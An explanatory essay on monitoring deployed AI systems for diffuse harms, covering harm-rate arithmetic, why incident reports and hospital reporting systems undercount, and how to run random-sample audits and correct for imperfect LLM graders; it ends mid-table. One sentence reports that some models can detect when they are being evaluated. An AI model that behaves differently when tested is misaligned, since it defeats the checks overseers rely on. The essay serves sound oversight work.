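# Monitoring deployed AI for small, frequent harms that incident reports miss

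## Small harms that add up, and how deployed AI is watched

Monitoring deployed AI means measuring how often a system goes wrong once people rely on it, whom the errors hurt, and whether these patterns change over time. The work falls mainly to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it with its own customers, staff or public. Sometimes one company does both.

Much monitoring of deployed AI looks for incidents, which are distinct events of harm or near-harm that someone identifies, records and reports. An AI system can also do a lot of damage without a single incident, through diffuse harm, which consists of many small losses or injuries that would not draw attention alone. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has struggled with this. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Paeth, Atherton and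 colleagues (2024), ask what a reporting system should do when harm is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

A rare severe accident is the opposite of a diffuse harm, because it is a single event large enough that somebody notices. A near miss does no damage but could have done a great deal, and the database accepts such events, including Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Diffuse harms do cause damage, but there is no single event to point to. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the term "standing condition" for a continuing low-severity harm across a large population with no clear beginning or end, and give psychological harm from talking with chatbots as an example. Other diffuse harms begin on a known day, when a company ships an update.

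### The arithmetic

The basic sum has three factors:

**total harm = exposure × harm rate × average severity**

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in conversations, decisions or users. The harm rate is the share of those in which a defined harm occurs. Severity is the average loss each time that harm occurs.

In an invented example, a benefits-advice assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, and in 1.0% of them it gives wrong advice that costs the user about $15. That makes 10,000 harmful conversations and about $150,000 in losses every week. An update then raises the share to 1.2%, or 12,000 conversations a week. Each loss is still no more than about $15, but together the additional losses come to about $30,000 a week, or $1.56 million over a year.

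The update may not have introduced any new kind of mistake. A reviewer who read all 12,000 harmed conversations might be unable to tell which 2,000 the update added, because they look just like the other 10,000. The change is visible only in the rate of harm. But tracking the rate alone is not enough, because if use of the assistant doubles while the rate stays at 1.0%, the weekly loss doubles too.

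Deployed AI systems can have so many users that even tiny rates matter. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. The figure counts these people whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, so it cannot be used as a harm rate, but it shows how many people a fraction of a percent can be.

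### Four patterns

Diffuse harm can build up in at least four ways, and they call for different ways of looking.

The benefits assistant makes small, unrelated errors that affect many people. Paeth and colleagues point out that this problem applies to language models in general, since even a small probability of hallucination (a fluent false statement) can affect thousands of people when an application has millions of monthly users.

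Small effects can also accumulate in one person. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, names dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation as harms that build slowly and rarely produce a reportable event. The study presents this as a limitation of its data, not as something it measured. If this is right, checking conversations one at a time is the wrong way to find these harms, because each of a teenager's two hundred chats with a companion bot might look harmless even if together they do harm.

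Small errors can also fall mostly on one group. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. An overall error rate can hide this kind of harm. If 5% of the benefits assistant's conversations come from one group and go wrong 10% of the time, while everyone else's go wrong about 0.5% of the time, the overall rate is still 1.0%.

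Finally, harm can come from a slight shift in every output. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) repeat an argument that subtle manipulation in political messaging could change an election result without violating any individual's rights. They catalogue such claims without judging how plausible they are, so this is only a possibility. A harm rate would be an awkward measure of it, since either none of the messages is harmful or all of them are. Monitors would have to measure the average lean of the outputs instead.

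### Can one add small harms together?

Adding up small losses assumes that each one is a harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm, roughly, as causing someone an outcome worse than a default when an alternative would have left them better off. They accept that people will disagree about the default. Say a claimant is entitled to $100 and, on the assistant's advice, gets $85. The assistant has cost her $15 if the default is correct advice, but it has not harmed her if the default is the $60 she would have claimed on her own. A deployer has to choose the default before counting harms, because changing it later would change the harm rate even if the system stayed the same.

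Adding up harms also treats one person's harm of 1 as equal to another's, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). Fifteen dollars may be a day's food for one claimant, while another may not notice losing it. Even if the units match, the total doesn't show who is harmed. The paper compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would feel quite differently about them if one policy picked its 1,000 at random and the other took them all from a poor minority.

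Their fix is to add up the individual harms, then add a fixed penalty if the average harm in any group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. This is workable, but someone has to list the groups in advance, and it doesn't protect a group that nobody thought to list, such as the residents of a few postcodes.

A deeper objection is that adding up harms ignores how large each one is. If harms simply add, some number of moderate headaches is worse than a premature death, which many people find absurd. Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a principled reason not to add them. It holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that allows it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry explains, people may object only on their own behalf, so many smaller complaints cannot outweigh one larger complaint. On this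 view, the $150,000 loss caused by the assistant counts only as separate $15 complaints, each from a different person.

Refusing to add up harms across people also has awkward results. Suppose five swimmers are stuck on one rock and one on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. None of the five has a stronger complaint than the lone swimmer, so contractualism seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists can reply that each of the five could object to a coin toss because it treats her as if she were not there. They have more trouble with a case based on the work of Derek Parfit, in which we can spare either one person a hundred years of agony or a million people a hundred years minus a day each. The one person has the strongest single complaint, but siding with that person looks wrong to anybody who thinks numbers count.

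Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a position in between. Smaller claims add up, but only if each is strong enough that its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 63.9% gave both of these answers. Another 31.2% thought no number of either could outweigh the death, and only 4.1% thought enough cases of either could. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and philosophers, and Voorhoeve doubts that they represent even those groups.

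For the benefits assistant I-versus-many puzzles of this kind matter less than one might expect. Relevance in Voorhoeve's sense is always relative to a competing claim. When the choice is between an assistant that errs 1.0% of the time and one that errs 1.2% of the time, the $15 losses compete with nothing graver, and they all count. The sum is fine for that comparison. It is a poor guide when the staff who would fix the $15 errors could instead fix a fault that costs a handful of claimants their homes, because then a bigger dollar total does not settle which fault should come first. (Voorhoeve's argument also covers only public action against naturally occurring harms. A deployer that causes the losses itself arguably owes its users more.)

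### Who watches, and what they can see

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a survey of monitoring practice. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal experts, one for outside experts and a larger one for a NIST consortium. The survey reports over 250 participants, although the attendance figures it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes to sort the participants' statements into themes. The team also sorted excerpts from 87 papers, none later than June 2025, into themes.

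They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

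Diffuse harm has no category of its own. Wrong benefits advice would fall under functionality, a user's growing dependence under human factors, and political bias under large-scale impacts, so three teams could each be responsible for part of the problem.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, wanted thresholds for deviation from them, and complained that they had no reliable reference answers to check outputs against. A deployer would need all three to notice a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%. These responses are evidence of what practitioners believe they lack, but Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and the literature they reviewed ends in mid-2025.

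These harms are hard to detect partly because nobody sees the whole chain from output to loss. A provider often does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and passes the information on, and privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent the deployer from doing so. The benefits office that runs the assistant can read the conversations, but it may never connect one of them to a claim that was underpaid by $15. The claimant may notice the short payment, but she does not know that 10,000 other conversations that week had the same result. A regulator mostly sees what the others choose or are required to send.

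Organisations usually rely on four layers of oversight, and diffuse harm can get through each of them.

Models are first tested before release, in controlled conditions, but real users ask questions that no tester wrote. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Small differences in error rate are hard to measure too. On a test of 1,000 questions, an assistant with a 1.0% error rate makes about 10 mistakes and one with a 1.2% rate makes about 12, a difference that chance alone often produces.

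After release, automatic filters scan an AI system's inputs and outputs and block forbidden content. They suit harms that are visible in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but not errors such as a wrong figure for a housing supplement, which looks just like a correct one.

Users complain only if they notice a loss and think it is worth reporting. One workshop participant expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

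Incident reports are the last layer, and they tend to describe something much larger than one bad answer. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites an AI Incident Database entry about the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which covers the department's use of the software rather than any particular failure of it. The paper proposes collecting and pooling individuals' reports of their own experiences. Participants in NIST's workshop similarly complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets would not report a harm as small as a $15 underpayment.

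## Why incident reports miss small, frequent harms

For a harmful conversation to be investigated as an incident, the user has to notice that the advice was wrong, see the result as a harm, blame the AI system rather than herself or a clerk, and take the trouble to report it. Then whoever receives the report has to judge it worth pursuing, a step known as triage.

### The pass rates multiply

Only people who pass one step reach the next, so the overall pass rate is the product of the rates at each step. For the benefits assistant, suppose, for illustration, that 20% of harmed users notice the error, half of those see it as a harm, half of those blame the assistant, and 4% of those who blame it report it.

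| | Share who pass | Usual week | Week after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed conversations | | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| User notices the error | 20% | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| User sees it as a harm | 50% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| User blames the assistant | 50% | 500 | 600 |
| User reports it | 4% | 20 | 24 |

The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.002, or one report for every 500 conversations in which someone is harmed. The update harms 2,000 more people a week, so the office receives four more reports a week.

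Nobody would notice four more reports. If people report independently of one another, a weekly count that averages 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), and roughly one week in five brings 24 or more reports even if the assistant hasn't changed. An analyst could compare the 11 weeks before the update with the 11 weeks after it. The expected totals are 220 and 264, a gap of about two standard deviations, but by then the update has cost users another $330,000.

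Even this assumes that the pass rates stay constant. If a news story about the assistant raises the share of aggrieved users who report from 4% to 4.8%, the office again gets 24 reports a week, but with no extra harm. Reports can also fall while harm rises. If the update makes wrong answers more convincing, so that only 16% of harmed users notice the error, 12,000 harmed conversations produce about 19 reports. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a change in harm cannot be distinguished from a change in reporting by the report count alone.

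Triage then removes some of the reports that do arrive. A caseworker with a queue full of late payments and lost documents will reasonably close a complaint about $15. Laws that require AI incident reports don't help much either, because most cover only far more severe harms.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a similar funnel for public databases, with six filters running from detection to whether the harm fits the database's scope, and likewise argues that the biases at each stage multiply. It predicts that sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims will get through and that slow or diffuse ones will drop out. This prediction is a judgement, not a measurement, because measuring a pass rate requires knowing how many harms occurred, including those that nobody reported.

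### Hospitals, where someone else did the counting

Researchers can check hospitals' incident reporting against patients' medical records, which exist whether or not anybody files a report. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

The inspectors took a random sample of 780 patients from about a million people on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme, mainly for older people) who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers screened the sample for signs of possible harm, such as a return to hospital within 30 days, and flagged 420 cases. Physicians read the records of those cases and identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked each hospital whether its reporting system had recorded the event. Hospitals answered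 for 293 events and had recorded 40 of them, which led to HHS OIG's national estimate of 14%.

Hospital administrators explained why the remaining events went unreported. They said staff had not thought 62% of all events reportable, because there was no obvious error, the problem was a known side effect, the harm was slight, or that kind of event happened all the time. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported in that case. These figures suggest that staff would have recognised about 38% of the events as reportable and that they reported a little over a third of those, or 14% of all events.

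The true capture rate could be higher, because the inspectors asked for the reports about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost them or preferred not to hand them over. The reasons are second-hand, since administrators were guessing at what their staff had thought.

HHS OIG found no statistically significant difference in reporting between serious and temporary harms, and hospital staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The kind of event seems to have mattered more than its severity. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment, and hospitals often train staff to look out for it, whereas a catheter infection develops over time and is a familiar sight to ward staff.

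A routine or gradual harm may go unreported as easily as a small one, even if it is grave. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that its incident reports miss only trivial harms.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The independent count came from an earlier record review, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, that review found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals supplied information on 266 of the events. Of those 266, hospitals had captured 94 (about 35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

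Hospitals most often missed an event because staff did not consider it a harm (46% of cases). Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospitals found another 20% of the missed events hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Hospital staff thought that only 8% of the missed events should have been captured. Most of the misses were therefore not lapses by the hospitals' own standards, and more diligent reporting under the same rules would have captured few of them.

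The 2025 figure of 35% counts events captured by any of a hospital's surveillance systems, not just by incident reports, so the increase from 14% in the earlier report should not be read as progress. According to Fierce Healthcare, 54% of the captured events came from record review, which is an active search for events.

The inspectors defined harm very broadly, which is a fair objection to their count. They included every undesirable outcome of care "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (report quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). A doctor might say that the expected side effect of a worthwhile drug isn't a harm, because the patient is better off with the drug than without it. That may be right when assigning blame, but a hospital that never records expected side effects can't notice when they become twice as common.

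Hospitals also fail to act on many of the events they do capture. In the 2012 study, staff reported 40 events, and hospitals investigated 28 and changed policy because of 5. In the 2025 study, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events on which inspectors had enough information, and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG found in a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and that they reported 5.

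### How trigger tools find more

The inspectors' nurses used a version of the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method for finding harm in medical records. A trigger is a clue that care may have hurt the patient, such as a dose of an antidote. A reviewer, usually a nurse, first looks through a record for triggers. A physician then reads the flagged records and decides whether harm occurred.

A university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, ran the tool on 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 960 records contained 271 harmful events. Staff had entered 17 of these, or 6.3%, in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

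Over the same four years, the hospital received 24,834 reports of harms, incidents and near misses. If the sample is representative, the hospital's 128,100 eligible admissions involved about 36,000 harmful events, of which 6.3%, or about 2,300, were reported. Most of the reports must therefore have been about something else. A deployer with a busy complaints inbox could easily mistake a large number of reports for evidence that most harms are reported.

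Trigger tools find more harms than incident reports because reviewers choose the records and look for harm themselves instead of relying on someone to report it. They can find harm whether or not the patient noticed it, and regardless of whom the ward blamed. Reviewers can still miss harm that left no trace in the record, or overlook evidence that is there.

How often trigger tools go wrong is not well established. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies. Of these, 75 used the Global Trigger Tool, but only about ten of those 75 reported its accuracy. On average, the tool had a sensitivity of 86.6% (the share of harmed patients it flags) and a specificity of 68.2% (the share of unharmed patients it leaves unflagged). It misses about one harmed patient in seven and flags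 nearly a third of unharmed patients, which is why a physician has to check. These percentages are approximate because the review took a simple average across quite different studies.

Conversation logs are the closest thing an AI deployer has to medical records, but they are less complete because they seldom show the loss that followed.

### Databases fed by the news

The best-known public sources on AI harms are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both depend heavily on journalists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that 123 named contributors had sent the AI Incident Database 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. It also found that most of the contributors who described their methods had come across an article and sent it in. The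 OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that stays in the news for longer can produce several entries.

Even if a reporter wrote about the benefits assistant, the story would probably produce one entry, whether the assistant had harmed 10,000 or 12,000 people that week.

Paeth and colleagues describe how this difficulty affects editors. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use or when the harm to the families ended. Editors could reasonably record one incident or one for each family, and the two choices give very different counts.

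Even a perfect count of harms would not give a rate, because incident databases do not record how much the systems are used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double because systems fail twice as often, people report more, detection has improved, or use has doubled. It isn't always obvious how to measure use, either. For medical AI, Santoro considers counting every output of the model, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient encounter in which it is running. Each gives a different rate for the same harms.

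A deployer can calculate a rate of reported harm more easily than the public can, because it can count its own conversations. But that rate will still be far too low if most harms go unreported. Twenty reports in a million conversations is a rate of 0.002%, while the benefits assistant's true harm rate is 1.0%.

A case study in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compares incident reports with estimates of how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who had sought support. A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The paper estimates that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

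| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | up sixfold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | up about 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | up threefold |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | down by nearly half |

In the database, the problem appeared to grow sixfold, but the estimates suggest that total harm grew much less and that each conversation became safer. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and take the share of bad responses from tests on especially challenging conversations, which may well overstate it. The paper's simulation gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and about 10% that both were rising. Most of the remaining probability fell on cases that were too close to call.

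### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars allow a firmer comparison because companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these mandatory reports with entries in the AI Incident Database. Crashes should be among the easiest AI harms for a database built from news reports to track, since they are visible, have a date and attract reporters.

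The database held between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at best, which was still not statistically significant.

The team then used each series separately to sort every month into one of six phases, which range from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to an endemic problem. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

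**κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

The score is poor partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared. The two series could not agree in those months, because the state's series never fell into the "no known occurrence" phase. (The paper's dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so either the dates or the month count is wrong.) In the other 39 months the two series agreed about a third of the time, which is better but still too low to rely on for tracking.

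Abraham and colleagues also tried to get useful information from the database by reading individual reports. Drawing on these and their knowledge of the industry, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They argue that these match important shifts in the risk, but they did the reading themselves and also had the state's figures, so the test wasn't blind. They also acknowledge that the turning points reflect how many cars were on the road, not how dangerous each car was. A deployer therefore couldn't use such turning points to tell whether its harm rate had gone from 1.0% to 1.2%.

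### Failures that set off no alarm

A deployer's automatic alerts may not make up for what users don't report. In a study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of gaps in automated coverage, though it also shows that human reports are useful. The figure covers only detected incidents, so it excludes failures that both the monitors and the users missed.

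*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 documented AI system failures, or 53%, as silent. In those cases, no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

Bajaj drew the cases from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own post-mortems and the technology press, so they are far from a random sample of failures. About four in five were of high or critical severity. The sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999 and which few people would call AI. Bajaj excluded 14 made-up composite cases from the 53% figure, but labelled the real cases without help. A second engineer independently labelled the type of failure in 20 cases and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but did not check whether the failures had been silent.

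The 53% figure is best treated as a description of 36 cases, because the sample leaves out failures that could move the share in either direction. Silent failures that nobody discovered could not have entered the sample, and including them would raise the figure. Including more of the small failures that an alert caught within minutes would lower it, but these rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

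The pattern within those cases is more useful, though the groups are tiny. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages and slow responses, was silent. All five evaluation failures were silent, but this is close to true by definition, because the measuring system itself was at fault. Of the 13 safety and compliance failures, a group that includes invented legal citations, 8 were silent. Standard software alerts check whether a system responds and how fast, so they would miss the benefits assistant giving a wrong housing supplement at normal speed.

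### What reports are still good for

Incident reporting still has support despite these limitations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that the AI governance literature generally favours it, and there are good reasons for that.

Incident reports can reveal a harm that nobody had imagined, which an audit would miss because it counts only the harms that someone has thought to define. Bajaj gives an example from March 2023, when developers found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had changed its behaviour without any announcement. No alert had fired, and the change was discovered through posts on developer forums about a week after it began.

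Incident reports also include details that a rate does not. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. All of them still relied on incident reports, although most knew that staff under-reported. They most valued first-hand accounts of the patient, the circumstances and what had gone wrong. Rutberg and colleagues see the strength of reporting as its ability to capture risks and near misses, which a search for actual injuries would miss, and they recommend using it alongside record review.

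Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some diffuse effects, leaving detection entirely to the people affected. This argument has some merit for harms that happen away from the system. But one claimant's report of an underpayment can only point to an error, not show how widespread it is.

Under the illustrative pass rates, reports could reveal within days that an error exists, but take months to show that it had become a fifth more common. If one harmed conversation in 500 leads to a report, the chance that *n* harmed conversations produce no report is 0.998 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about 1,500 conversations. The benefits assistant reaches that number in little more than a day.

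More users produce more reports of a harm only if some cases get through every step of the reporting process. A teenager who is growing dependent on a companion bot may see no harm in it (users sometimes rate harmful chats above harmless ones), and no single reader can notice a slight political lean across millions of answers, so more users would not produce more reports of either problem.

Catching small, frequent harms also requires sorting complaints differently. A caseworker who ranks complaints by the size of the loss will close one about $15, even if the error behind it is new. Sorting by type of error instead may help the caseworker notice that the assistant has begun to misread the housing supplement. Analysts can also pool complaints that are weak on their own to find a group that the system is harming. Once the benefits office knows about the housing error, it can check a random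 sample of conversations for the same mistake, including those that nobody complained about.

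## Estimating a harm rate from a random sample

In a random-sample audit, the auditor picks conversations at random, reads them and counts the harmful ones. The people harmed don't have to notice or report anything, so a claimant who never learned that she lost $15 is as likely to be counted as one who complained.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Across its policies, that share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

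### Running the audit

The auditor starts with a written rubric that defines the harm. The benefits office's rubric might count a conversation as harmful if the assistant gave an amount, rule or deadline that was wrong on that day, and a claimant who relied on it would lose at least $5 compared with correct advice. Correct advice is therefore the baseline for measuring a loss. The date matters because benefit rates change, and an answer that was right in March may be wrong in April.

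Some cases will still be unclear, such as when the assistant gives a wrong figure and corrects it two messages later. The rubric should include graded examples of such cases before grading starts, because two graders who judge them differently will report different harm rates for the same assistant.

Next the auditor lists every conversation in the period. Conversations missing from the list can't be sampled, and the ones that are easy to leave out (abandoned chats, phone calls, chats in languages the staff can't read) may well have the highest error rates.

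A simple way to draw the sample is to have a computer give each conversation a random number as it arrives, then keep the 14,000 with the lowest numbers at the end of the week. Reading Monday morning's conversations, or the ones that users marked with a thumbs-down, is easier but measures the harm rate only among those conversations.

Graders then apply the rubric, ideally without knowing which version of the assistant produced each conversation. Two graders should independently grade the same subset of conversations to show how often they disagree when applying the rubric.

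Suppose the graders find 140 harmful conversations among the 14,000, or 1.0%. Another random draw would have given a slightly different count, so the office needs an interval as well as an estimate. With *p* as the share found and *n* as the number of conversations read, the usual 95% margin is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

Here the margin of error is about 0.165 percentage points, giving an interval of roughly 0.84% to 1.16%. If the office repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For a week with a million conversations, this interval means about 8,400 to 11,600 harmful conversations and losses of $125,000 to $175,000. Under the pass rates assumed earlier, the complaints inbox would have received 20 reports.

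The size of the service hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 14,000 conversations is about as precise for a system with 100 million conversations as for one with a million, so a large deployer can't claim that it has too many conversations to audit.

### How many conversations to read

An audit large enough to estimate a harm rate may be too small to detect a change in it. If the office reads 14,000 conversations before the update and 14,000 after it, a standard test will detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% only about 36% of the time.

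The size needed for a comparison depends on two choices. One is how often the office will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed, conventionally 5%. The other is power, the chance of detecting a real change, conventionally 80%. Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the sample needed in each period:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012, the answer is about 42,600 conversations in each period, or 85,200 altogether. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many. (An office that repeats the test every week will also get more false alarms than 5% suggests, a problem that control charts address.)

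An audit that finds no cases of a harm can still put an upper limit on its rate. Suppose graders read 30,000 conversations and find none in which the AI advised someone to withdraw a valid claim. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.9999 to the power 30,000, or about 5%. The audit therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence. A shortcut for estimating this limit, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of conversations read. At a rate just below the limit, nearly 100 claimants a week could still be getting the advice.

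Even that assumes that graders recognise every case they read. If they catch only 80%, the limit is about 1 in 8,000.

### Reading more of the risky conversations

Most conversations in a simple random sample are harmless, so reading them uses most of the budget. An auditor who knows where errors cluster can divide the conversations into groups, called strata, and read more from the riskier groups.

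Say that 10% of the assistant's conversations concern the housing supplement and go wrong 6% of the time, while the rest go wrong about 0.44% of the time. The overall rate is still 1.0%. The office can split its 14,000 readings between the groups in different ways:

| Housing / other conversations read | Harmful ones found | Raw share harmful | Margin after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 / 12,600 (plain random) | 140 | 1.0% | ±0.17 points |
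| 4,000 / 10,000 | 284 | 2.0% | ±0.14 points |
| 12,000 / 2,000 | 729 | 5.2% | ±0.27 points |

When the office oversamples housing questions, the raw share is a wrong estimate of the harm rate across all conversations. To correct it, the office multiplies each group's harm rate by that group's share of all conversations and adds the results: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.44% = 1.0%.

Reading 4,000 housing conversations gives about the same precision as a plain random sample of 20,000. Reading 12,000 finds many more errors, which may help the engineers, but leaves so few readings for the other 90% of conversations that the overall estimate is less precise than with no oversampling.

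Pinterest does this item by item instead of in groups. Dobi and colleagues set each item's chance of selection in proportion to its views times a risk score from the company's safety models. They then divide each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score isn't used to judge whether an item breaks the rules, so a worse scoring model should mostly widen the interval without biasing the estimate. They add a small constant to every score so that an item scored as safe can still enter the sample. Without the constant, the audit could never find a kind of harm that the safety models had missed.

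Even a large random sample may contain none of the rarest failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests methods that sample from models altered to fail more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. With the same number of labels applied to samples drawn directly from the original model, most of the failures studied never appeared. But some of the reweighted estimates were far too low when the altered model failed in different ways from the original, and far too high when the estimate depended on a single rare failure. The approach also requires control of the model, which most deployers don't have.

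### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading 42,600 conversations at three minutes each takes about 2,130 hours, and the office has to do it twice. Language models are a tempting substitute for human readers. Dobi and colleagues report that model labelling made Pinterest's process about 15 times faster than human review alone and cut its operating cost by more than 90%.

A model grader makes mistakes, though, and they don't cancel out. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations with a true harm rate of 1.0%:

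- 1,000 are harmful, and the grader flags 800 of them.
- 99,000 are harmless, and the grader flags 990 of them by mistake.

The grader flags 1,790 conversations, or 1.79%. More than half of these flags are false, even with a specificity of 99%, because there are 99 harmless conversations for each harmful one and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

If the office knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards. The flagged rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

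**flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

**flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the benefits assistant, the formula gives (0.0179 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0079 / 0.79 = 1.0%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, where tests are also imperfect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the grader does better than chance. If the grader flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, the denominator is zero.

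The danger for monitoring is that the grader's accuracy can change between audits:

| | True harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 80% | 99.0% | 1.79% |
| Harm rises | 1.2% | 80% | 99.0% | 1.95% |
| Grader becomes slightly less specific | 1.0% | 80% | 98.8% | 1.99% |
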